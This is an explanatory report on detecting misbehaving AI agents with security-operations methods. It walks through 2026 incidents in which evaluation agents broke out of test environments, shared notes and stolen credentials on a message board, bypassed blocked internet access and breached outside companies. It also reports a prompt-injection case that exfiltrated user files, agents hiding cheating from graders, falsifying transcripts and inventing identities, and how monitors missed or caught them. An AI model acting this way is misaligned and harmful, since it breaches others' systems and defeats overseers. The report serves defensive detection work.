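# Detecting misbehaving AI agents with methods built for human intruders

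## How security teams detect intruders, and the case for watching AI agents the same way

Intrusion detection means finding attackers inside a computer network by examining the records that its machines, connections and accounts produce. Companies developed it to catch people such as criminals, spies and, occasionally, their own employees. Many of the same companies now run AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line, a file system or an online service to work through a task over many steps. Some agents have done things their operators did not allow. In July 2026, a group of agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents like these work on the same machines and networks as a human intruder would, so operators could in principle monitor them with security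 tools they already own. Whether this works depends on how those tools detect people and how closely a misbehaving agent's traces resemble a human intruder's.

### From log line to decision

An organisation's security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches its systems. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook for such teams, describes work that runs from monitoring and detection through analysis to response and recovery. SOCs rely on telemetry, the records that computers, networks and accounts produce about what happens on them. Sensors on laptops and servers record which programs start, which files they open and under which account. Network devices record which machine connected to which. Identity systems record logins and the use of credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens). MITRE rates data from endpoints, the machines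 themselves, as generally more informative than network traffic for both noticing and confirming an intrusion.

No team can read all of this. The current guide from the US standards institute NIST, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to send their logs to a small number of central servers. Software there combines entries from different sources and filters them down to a set that people can examine. Much of the filtering relies on detection rules, which are written conditions that raise an alert when telemetry meets them.

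In an invented example, a laptop in the accounts department connects to three hundred other machines within a minute at two in the morning, always using the port (a numbered entry point) for remote administration. The sensor on the laptop logs one line per connection, with the time, account, program and destination. No single line is remarkable, but a rule on the central server counts how many machines each laptop contacts on that port. When the count passes fifty in five minutes, the software raises an alert and opens a ticket. An analyst then triages the ticket, which means quickly judging whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. She looks up whose laptop it is, which program opened the connections and how that program got there. If the program arrived an hour earlier as an email attachment, an intruder is probably looking for the next machine to take over, so she cuts the laptop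 off from the network and suspends the account. If the IT department installed the program that evening as a new inventory tool, she closes the ticket and adds an exception to the rule.

The three hundred log lines are identical in both endings, so the security team has to judge from who owns the account and what that person had reason to do.

The NIST guide defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. It defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates security policies or rules of acceptable use. This definition doesn't require a human attacker or malice, so an AI agent that oversteps its operator's rules also causes an incident.

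Once the SOC has declared an incident, it must choose between containing the incident at once and watching for a while to learn how far the intruder has got. Nelson and colleagues warn that deliberately delaying containment can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access. They also note that the signs of an attack may be clearer in its later stages, when the damage may be much larger. A SOC can act only where the organisation lets it. MITRE's handbook recommends a charter, signed by executives, that sets out what the team may do, and treats this as being as necessary to the work as staff and data.

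Defenders already use language models to help detect intruders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses them to sort its telemetry, and it flagged the July intrusion by correlating the resulting signals.

### Measuring a detector

Every detector misses some harmful events and flags some harmless ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of harmful events it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Both rates are properties of the detector, at least for a given kind of traffic. The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, and it depends on where the detector is installed. Analysts notice the detector's precision, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be real and depends on all three rates. When harmful events are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the false-positive rate is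 low, because there are so many harmless events to flag. The same detector may therefore work well in one network and be useless in another.

A published detection rate can mislead on its own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that an automatic approval mode in Claude Code, its programming agent, catches about 83 percent of "overeager" actions before they execute. That is a true-positive rate, so it does not show what share of the actions the mode stops deserved stopping. The unit being counted also matters. A single agent session may contain thousands of commands, so a detector that seldom flags a harmless command may still flag many harmless sessions.

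Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to tune their monitoring until both kinds of error fall to acceptable levels. Those levels depend largely on how many alerts the analysts can investigate and how much damage a miss could do.

### Outsiders, insiders and agents

Security teams divide attackers by whether they start with legitimate access. An outsider has none and must get in by tricking an employee, exploiting a flaw or stealing a password. The outsider must then explore an unfamiliar network and move from one compromised machine to others, which is called lateral movement. Few employees ever do these things as part of their jobs, so a rule like the one about the laptop can flag this behavior.

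An insider starts with a working account. *Defining Insider Threats*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, counts anyone who uses authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", so the term covers careless employees as well as thieves. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the research, reports that many attacks by malicious insiders are harder to detect than attacks from outside. Mika Aalto, head of the security company Hoxhunt, explained in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that security teams are looking for "needles in boxes of needles", because everyone they watch is an authorised user and nearly all of them are doing their jobs.

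Homoliak and colleagues point out that an outsider already operating inside the network is often hard to tell from an insider. Some of the literature therefore separates traitors, who abuse their own access, from masqueraders, who act under someone else's identity.

An AI agent holds valid credentials, works inside the network and acts on somebody's behalf. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) define insider risk by two elements, authorised access and a damaging action, and argue that AI models in government service meet both. They cite GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, as evidence of access. It has passed 1.3 million users, and staff use it to build agents that may handle the Department of War's most sensitive unclassified data. They also cite experiments in which models took damaging actions, including sabotaging work, leaking information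 and resorting to blackmail. They conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose.

That is too strong, even though the two elements do carry over. An employee is one person with one account and fairly regular hours, while an operator may run hundreds of copies of an agent around the clock. The defences differ too. Insider programmes rely on background checks, on managers who notice that a colleague has changed, and on the fear of punishment. Of these, only background checks have a fair counterpart for models, in the tests that developers run before release. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no such test can detect the "agentic insider threat". This follows from the survey's definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation and diverge afterwards.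 The definition leaves open how many real agents fit it, but the advice to put more weight on monitoring agents while they work holds regardless of the number.

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and whoever operates the model may be able to read it. This gives defenders an advantage that no employer has when monitoring staff.

Official guidance on insider threats has been slow to cover AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues found that most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026 for the first time since 2020, but SecureWorld noted that the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees and omits agents that are themselves the insider. An older academic definition, cited by Homoliak and colleagues, would have included agents without changes. In 2005, the computer scientist Matt Bishop used the word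 for any "trusted entity" with the power to break at least one rule.

### Three ways for an agent to misbehave

Here, a misbehaving agent is one that does something its operator did not allow. This can have quite different causes.

*Overreach*, the most ordinary kind of misbehavior, occurs when an agent exceeds its permissions while pursuing its assigned task. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a small case from 8 May 2026. An agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using material behind several Google Drive links, but it had no internet access. This made the task impossible, which nobody had intended. After a long stretch of reasoning, the agent tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. The attempt failed. As far as anyone can tell, the agent was only trying to finish the spreadsheet.

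*Hijacking* means that someone else's instructions take over the agent. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the agent will read it and the agent treats the text as a command. An outside researcher showed Anthropic such a case in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent followed hidden instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder, read other files there, and uploaded them to an account the attacker controlled. The product's network filter let the upload through because it went to an address the filter had to allow. Anthropic has since closed the gap. A hijacked agent uses an insider's credentials to serve an outsider's aims, much like the masquerader in the older literature.

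The third possibility is that the agent pursues *aims of its own*, which neither its operator nor an attacker gave it. The evidence comes mostly from research settings. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to alter or disable the mechanism meant to oversee them. They caution that behaviour in an adversarial test may not recur in deployment, where they mention only occasional anomalies. Of the three possibilities, this one has the least support from documented cases, but it would worry a defender most because an agent with such aims would always have a reason to hide them.

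OpenAI found that agents that had cheated on a task sometimes tried to hide the cheating from the automated grader, though OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

Anthropic also lists user misuse as a risk, where a person directs an agent to do harm through malice or carelessness. If the person intends harm, they are the insider and the agent is a powerful tool. Misuse can still be hard to distinguish from hijacking. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code, and the agent carried out the data theft in 24 of 25 trials. The instructions came from the legitimate user, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch. Anthropic remarked that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

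An analyst with only logs to go on often cannot tell whether an agent was overeager, misled or deliberately misbehaving. An unexpected connection to an outside server, for example, looks the same in all three cases. The cause may not matter much in the first hour of a response, but it matters later, when someone has to decide whether to rewrite the task, look for a poisoned file or withdraw the model.

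### Two networks, two sets of records

Agents run in many places, but two settings account for most of the evidence, and a defender has rather different material in each.

In a developer's research network, agents run in large numbers for training and testing. At OpenAI, each run had its own container, an isolated software environment with a command line, a programming language and sometimes a browser. Some runs were security tests in which the agent was assigned to attack a target, and for these OpenAI switched off certain safeguards to measure what the model could do. The defender in this setting owns nearly everything, including the machines, the network, the identity system, the model and the transcripts, which record the agent's messages, tool calls and written reasoning. After the July incident, OpenAI could search the reasoning from millions of past runs for signs of misconduct.

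A company can hold records of its agents' activity without monitoring those records. OpenAI says that before July, it monitored written reasoning mainly in its internal coding agents rather than in research runs. It has since extended that monitoring to training and evaluation, and it is adding sensors on the host machines and a common baseline of network and identity monitoring. Attribution was also difficult because many research runs, by design, used the same credential for the package server, so an account name in that server's log could not by itself show which agent had acted.

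On a customer's business network, by contrast, the company may have a mature SOC, with sensors on every laptop and years of rules, but it did not build the agent, and how much of the transcript it receives depends on the product. What the customer's sensors can record also varies across Anthropic's three main products. Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, with access to files, commands and the network, so an ordinary endpoint sensor may be able to record what it does. When Claude runs code in the chat product claude.ai, the code runs on Anthropic's servers, and the customer's machines record little beyond a web session. Claude Cowork runs its code on the user's desktop inside a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. The isolation protects the rest of the desktop from the agent, but it also prevents the customer's endpoint sensors from recording more than a single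 opaque process. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Losing the endpoint data is serious because a SOC relies heavily on it.

Identity is a problem for the customer as well. A sponsored post for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, observes that in many companies an agent works with the permissions of the employee who started it. Unless the agent has a separate identity, the log cannot show whether the agent or the employee acted. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, adds that many organisations do not record whether a step was a person's decision, an agent's suggestion that a person approved, or fully automatic. The analyst in the invented case asked whose account it was and what that person had reason to do. If an agent was using the account, she may get the name of an employee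 who was not working at the time.

### The argument for reusing the old methods

The case for pointing a SOC's existing methods at AI agents is seldom spelled out. It needs four things to be true.

1. An agent's harmful actions leave records that the defender collects and reads.
2. Those actions resemble what human intruders do, closely enough for methods built around human intruders to pick them out.
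3. Legitimate agent work seldom resembles it.
4. Someone with the authority to stop the agent acts on the alert in time.

All four are empirical claims that may hold in one network and fail in another, and the following sections test each against experiments, field data and the incidents of 2026. If harmful actions go unrecorded or don't look like an intrusion, the true-positive rate falls. If ordinary agent work triggers the same rules, the false-positive rate rises and precision drops. If a correct alert leads to no action, it prevents no harm, regardless of these rates.

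An agent can reach a file or a server only through a machine, connection or account, and telemetry usually covers these. It doesn't cover some places, such as a sealed virtual machine, and sometimes the record exists but is uninformative. Anthropic warns that after a successful prompt injection, the log may show only an authorised request that succeeded.

The July incident is the best evidence that misbehaving agents resemble human intruders. OpenAI reported that its agents raised their own privileges and moved laterally through production systems, and it compared their conduct to coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors. Patel describes a counterexample at a large financial firm, which he does not name. While investigating a phishing email, an AI assistant in the firm's SOC queried personnel and payroll data to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved this, but the assistant's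 access was broad enough to permit it. No step looked like a break-in, and the queries came to light in an audit.

The assumption that legitimate agent work seldom looks like an attack seems the least plausible. A programming agent starts programs, reads through whole directories, uses credentials and retries when something fails, and it does this very fast and at any hour. In a developer's security tests, agents attack targets because they are assigned to, so an analyst who traces an alert to such a test has a ready innocent explanation.

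Security staff may see no need to act even when they correctly identify the source of an alert. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert for a port sweep in the research network. Responders correctly traced it to agents in a security evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

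## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents: which alarms went off and what followed

The alert of 27 June was one of several signs that agents in OpenAI's research network were going beyond what the company allowed. One came in May and another on 5 July, both before any agent had entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since published a technical report that gives the times of many of the events to the minute, which makes this the best-documented case of its kind. For most of the alarms, we can establish what set them off, who investigated and what they decided.

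### Warnings at OpenAI before the intrusion

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the internal package server. One agent needed a file that its task did not provide, so it left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Others found the notes and added their own. They could do this with the shared credential, without breaking in. By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet, against OpenAI's rules.

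Around that date, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI mentions no response, and training continued. Training of a new, "highly persistent" experimental model began on 11 June, according to Willison's (2026) blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which bases the date on a conference talk by OpenAI. That model had access to the same server and later drove most of the intrusion.

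On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, gained administrator control of the package server. The port-sweep alert followed the next day. In a port sweep, a machine tries ports on many other machines to find out which respond. Responders found activity that the alert had not shown. Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server as a message board and to get into the rest of the network. Each agent had been assigned one target program, and the assignment did not include the research network. The on-call staff still saw no need to stop the run, and OpenAI does not explain why.

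The agents kept control of the server for another week, then overloaded it, and it went down late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July. During the recovery, responders discovered an administrator-level takeover, including an account and added programs that OpenAI had not authorised. The takeover was nine days old by then. The agents had no need to cause the outage, and without it they might have kept control for longer.

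OpenAI quickly took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. It resumed the security tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the information had not reached those leaders, who saw the problem as a faulty product to patch. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, no more than a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. They set up a new message board that afternoon.

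### A weekend inside Hugging Face

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent found another way out. A detection rule can pick up a blocked connection from a supposedly sealed test environment, but OpenAI's timeline shows no alert for this one, or for anything else between 5 July and 19 July.

The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host material about their test. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet, and early on Saturday 11 July one agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon an agent ran its first command there. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters (groups of machines that software manages as a unit). They also downloaded four private code repositories.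 Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, and the last action the company recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without a warning from OpenAI, which didn't know about it. Hugging Face credits the detection to its AI-assisted triage, but the detection came late. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later findings, several layers of its security software produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their severity in time. The attack ran from Saturday to Monday, so low weekend staffing was probably part of the problem. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

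The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model powered the agents or who was running them. It thought the model could be either a commercial one with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one. The agents had worked through a machine that a third party rented from a cloud company, so the traffic did not point directly to OpenAI.

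On 27 July, Hugging Face published a reconstruction of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which lists about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's daily counts peak at 7,677 on Saturday 11 July. Roughly 4,900 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got inside Hugging Face's systems, and many of those were on other people's machines. Hugging Face knows about them because its staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the rented machine while fighting off the attack. The 17,600 figure is therefore a count of what investigators could reconstruct afterwards, and it doesn't show how much the company's detectors picked up at the time.

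Hugging Face did not think the weaknesses themselves were unusual. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, it argues that agents let an attacker test more routes and replace failed ones faster, and that they give defenders more evidence to interpret.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected any OpenAI data. OpenAI had not yet connected the breach with its own tests.

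OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls (requests about accounts and permissions) made under the package server's roles. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but had no reason to link it to Hugging Face. They began stopping the active runs at 17:37. By then, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

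The clean-up in the first hours of 20 July indicates how far the agents had spread. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about revoking these, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies thus established a link by talking to each other that neither had found through its alarms. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days after its agents first entered Hugging Face's systems.

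By then, OpenAI's security monitoring had raised three alerts, for a port sweep, an outage and odd account activity. All three pointed to real misbehaviour, and none required a detector designed for AI agents. But none concerned the attack on Hugging Face, which started after the alert on 5 July and ended before the one on 19 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

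### Seven hundred agents

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents on the main message board at roughly 1,200, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the highly persistent research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

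Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could have solved as intended. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

Hugging Face's summary calls its attacker "the agent", but the attack consisted of hundreds of separate runs at OpenAI, each with its own transcript, that shared credentials and techniques. A monitor that checked one run at a time would have covered only a fragment of the attack. The message board on the package server held far more in one place, and anyone who had opened it by mid-July would have had good reason to worry. OpenAI's copy of that part of the server contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million carried communication between agents. After an initial inspection of the rest, Wijk and colleagues thought that fewer than 5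 percent looked like ordinary use of the server.

The investigators also disagree with Hugging Face about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' commands that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning as well, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Their view is better supported because it rests on what the agents wrote while deciding what to do.

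The investigators describe several limits to their work. OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Agents had falsified small parts of some of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

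The headcounts are still fairly reliable. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The detailed stories about individual agents deserve more caution. The agreed scope of the investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so what the public knows about the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July comes from OpenAI itself, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

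### Who noticed in the British, Meta and Google cases

An ordinary network alarm also exposed misbehaving agents at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. In 122 attempts at two security challenges, the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The worst case, according to Out-Law, involved an agent that tried to get harmful code accepted by an open-source project and made up online identities to argue for it. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

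According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute discovered the activity after its security monitoring flagged a test system connecting through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute then ended the running tests and quarantined systems. The researchers had deliberately given the models internet access (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026), so an alarm on any outside connection would have been useless. Tor stood out because the tests had no obvious use for it.

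It is less clear who first noticed the incidents at Meta and Google. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces this to a configuration error that allowed internet access, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed the error on Irregular, an outside company that tests models. Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Google confirmed those intrusions only months later (Willison, 2026).

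### Anthropic's search for intrusions that raised no alarm

No alarm prompted Anthropic to look for incidents. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the same day began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Irregular had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had live internet access, although the prompt told Claude that there was none.

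A conventional monitor might have flagged a good deal of the activity in these runs. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Another extracted credentials from a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a malware scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

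The victims seem to have noticed no more than Anthropic did. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that none of the affected organisations had detected the activity. The evidence is firm for only two of them, because Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. PyPI's security systems did remove the malicious package automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

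Hugging Face, by comparison, noticed its intruders within days. But it faced hundreds of agents at once, while each of Anthropic's runs involved a single agent that used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The size of the attack may therefore explain the difference as much as the quality of the defence does.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It now holds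 that the models were reckless and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The way a case came to light limits what a defender can conclude from it. The alerts at OpenAI and at the British institute show that conventional alarms can go off when agents misbehave. They don't show how often this happens, because an intrusion that sets off no alarm usually stays unknown. If alarms caught four of twenty intrusions and nobody searched for the rest, the public would know of only four, all of them detected. Anthropic's search started from runs instead of alarms, so it comes closer to a fair count. It found four incidents, all of which the company had missed when they happened.

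Four incidents are too few to estimate a miss rate, and all of them come from tests that the same partner built. The wider search could find only agents that had left signs of internet access in a stored transcript, so it could have missed an agent that misused data inside the company's own network. The OpenAI case is limited as evidence for a different reason, which is that its agents were trying to hide from the automated grader, as Wijk and colleagues also found. The alarms that went off were therefore not tested against agents trying to hide from a security team.

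Both companies have since considered how newer monitors would have handled the incidents they know about. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning after the fact missed the PyPI case because it treated as true the model's claim that everything around it was a simulation. OpenAI is more confident about its own monitoring of written reasoning, which it says would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-positive rate. Someone would also have had to stop the tests in response to the page, and nobody had stopped them after the correct diagnosis of 27 June.

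## Catalogues of attacker behaviour and the detection rules written from them

A human intruder could have set off any of the three alerts at OpenAI. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, records what real attackers do. SOCs and software vendors use it to decide which detection rules to write. If misbehaving agents do the same things as the attackers in the catalogue, the existing rules should detect them too.

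### From a technique to a rule

ATT&CK describes attacks at three levels. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in the attack, such as getting credentials. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as searching a machine for unprotected credentials. A procedure is one attacker's use of a technique, including the tool and the command. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release for company networks contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of the techniques. It also documents 178 groups of attackers.

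Software cannot compare a general description of a technique with a log, so somebody has to turn the description into a condition on particular records. Since October 2025, ATT&CK has offered more help with this through "detection strategies", which set out a general approach to detecting a technique, and "analytics", which adapt that approach to a particular platform (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, 2025). The October 2026 release has 1,770 analytics for company networks.

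Take the technique that ATT&CK calls Unsecured Credentials. Amazon's command-line tool for its cloud service usually keeps a user's access keys in a text file in that user's home folder. Any program running under the same account can read the file, and so can an intruder who controls the account. Two kinds of telemetry are relevant here. ATT&CK calls them File Access, a record that a program opened a file, and Process Creation, a record that one program started another. In an invented case, a worker (a background program) that converts uploaded datasets starts a small utility, and the utility prints the contents of the key file. The combined record and a simple rule could look like this:

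| Field in the log | Value in this event | Condition in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Action | File opened | File opened |
| File | The account's cloud key file | On a list of files that hold cloud credentials |
| Program | A utility that prints files | Absent from a list of tools that normally use these keys |
| Started by | Dataset worker | None, but the alert includes it |
| Account | The worker's service account | None, but the alert includes it |

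The first three fields meet their conditions, so the central server raises an alert. The last two give the analyst a place to start, because a dataset worker has no obvious reason to print cloud keys. The rule would also raise an alert whenever backup software copied the home folder, so the team would probably add that software to the list of permitted tools. In its guidance for health organisations, MITRE recommends converting a rule from a public collection to the organisation's own log format and then testing whether it works as expected.

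This rule covers only one way of carrying out the technique. Programs often receive keys through environment variables, settings passed to a program when it starts, and detecting the theft of those keys takes a different rule. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre run by MITRE, calls each behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique an "implementation". A security team can claim to cover a technique when its rules cover only one of several implementations. The centre's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, in which high coverage of techniques hid such gaps. Another of the centre's studies examined 144 openly published rules for Windows and concluded that their ATT&CK labels alone did not show how good the detection was.

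### What ATLAS adds for AI agents

ATT&CK began as a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. Its companion, MITRE ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that work through them, such as prompt injection. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, says ATLAS contains tactics, techniques, sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies, but lists no equivalent of ATT&CK's analytics. A SOC that wants to detect an ATLAS technique may therefore have to work out for itself which log fields to use.

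In October 2025, MITRE added the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents, developed with Zenity, a company that sells security products for agents. Several entries in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) concern an agent's configuration, which an attacker can examine to learn what tools the agent has and what triggers it, or search for credentials. Another, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, covers data that leaves an organisation through one of the agent's own tools.

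An online overview titled *MITRE ATLAS* lists two techniques added in February 2026. Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool covers releasing a malicious tool for agents to pick up, and Escape to Host covers breaking out of a container or sandbox through an agent's tools. The overview takes its version numbers mostly from Vectra AI instead of MITRE's own change log, so the exact release is less certain than the techniques.

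The same month, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) used ATLAS to analyse incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. It mapped the attackers' steps to find the "chokepoint" techniques they relied on, which would be sensible first targets for detection rules. Teams can also rehearse attacks to test whether their rules detect them. In May, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reported that it had helped create playbooks for these rehearsals, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbots.

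Most of the agent techniques in ATLAS describe an outsider doing something to an agent or through it, so they fit hijacking well. They fit less well when an agent oversteps on its own, since no attacker is reading its configuration or planting a tool. Escape to Host is an exception, because an agent can break out of its sandbox with or without an attacker behind it. But ATT&CK has had a technique of that name for years, covering any program that breaks out of a container, so a SOC may already have rules for it.

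### The Hugging Face intrusion, stage by stage

Elastic, a company that sells security software, has compared the July attack on Hugging Face with both catalogues and with its own detection rules. The agents entered through a malicious dataset. They used one weakness to make a worker disclose local files and another to make it run their code. They then harvested credentials, gained control of the underlying machine and spread through several clusters run by Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing containers. Arranged by stage, the main techniques and rules in Elastic's mapping are these:

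| Stage | Technique | What the rules pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and first commands | Exploit Public-Facing Application; Command and Scripting Interpreter; AI Supply Chain Compromise (from ATLAS) | A worker starts a command shell or a download tool |
| Collecting credentials | Unsecured Credentials | A program gathers secrets from environment variables or searches files for them |
| Taking over machines and clusters | Valid Accounts; Remote Services; Container and Resource Discovery | An account reads many secrets, creates a container with excessive rights or uses a cloud key from a new address |
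| Communicating with the outside | Application Layer Protocol | A program contacts an unusual domain or a file-sharing service |

Each main stage of the operation inside Hugging Face's network matches at least one catalogued technique and has at least one existing detection rule. Willison likewise calls the operation "a classic attack pattern".

The agents' trial and error may even have given conventional rules more activity to detect, since a careful human intruder would probably cause fewer refused requests. According to Elastic, a list of permitted addresses blocked the agents' early attempts to read data about Hugging Face's cloud machines, and they then switched to local files. Refused requests often leave a record, and several of Elastic's Kubernetes rules raise an alert when the system denies a request from an unusual source.

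The match is less close elsewhere. Elastic's rules for the entry stage mostly detect a worker starting an unexpected program, but the first of the two weaknesses made the worker disclose files through its normal functions. The agents also moved their communications between ordinary public services, so defenders had no fixed address to block. Elastic's list has no technique for hundreds of agents sharing notes and stolen credentials on a message board.

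Some of the rules apply only when a known AI tool, or a program it started, carries out the action. A company can use these rules to monitor its own agents. At Hugging Face, however, the agents sent their commands from outside, and the company's sensors would have recorded a dataset worker carrying them out. A rule that depends on recognising an AI tool would probably have matched nothing.

A larger problem is that Elastic sells these rules and chose them after the attack, using public reports. It also replayed the intrusion through its product for grouping related alerts, but with public information and mock data. The mapping therefore matches rules to reported behaviour without establishing that they would have raised alerts on Hugging Face's systems, or how many false alarms they would have raised there on an ordinary day. Elastic says it does not claim complete coverage.

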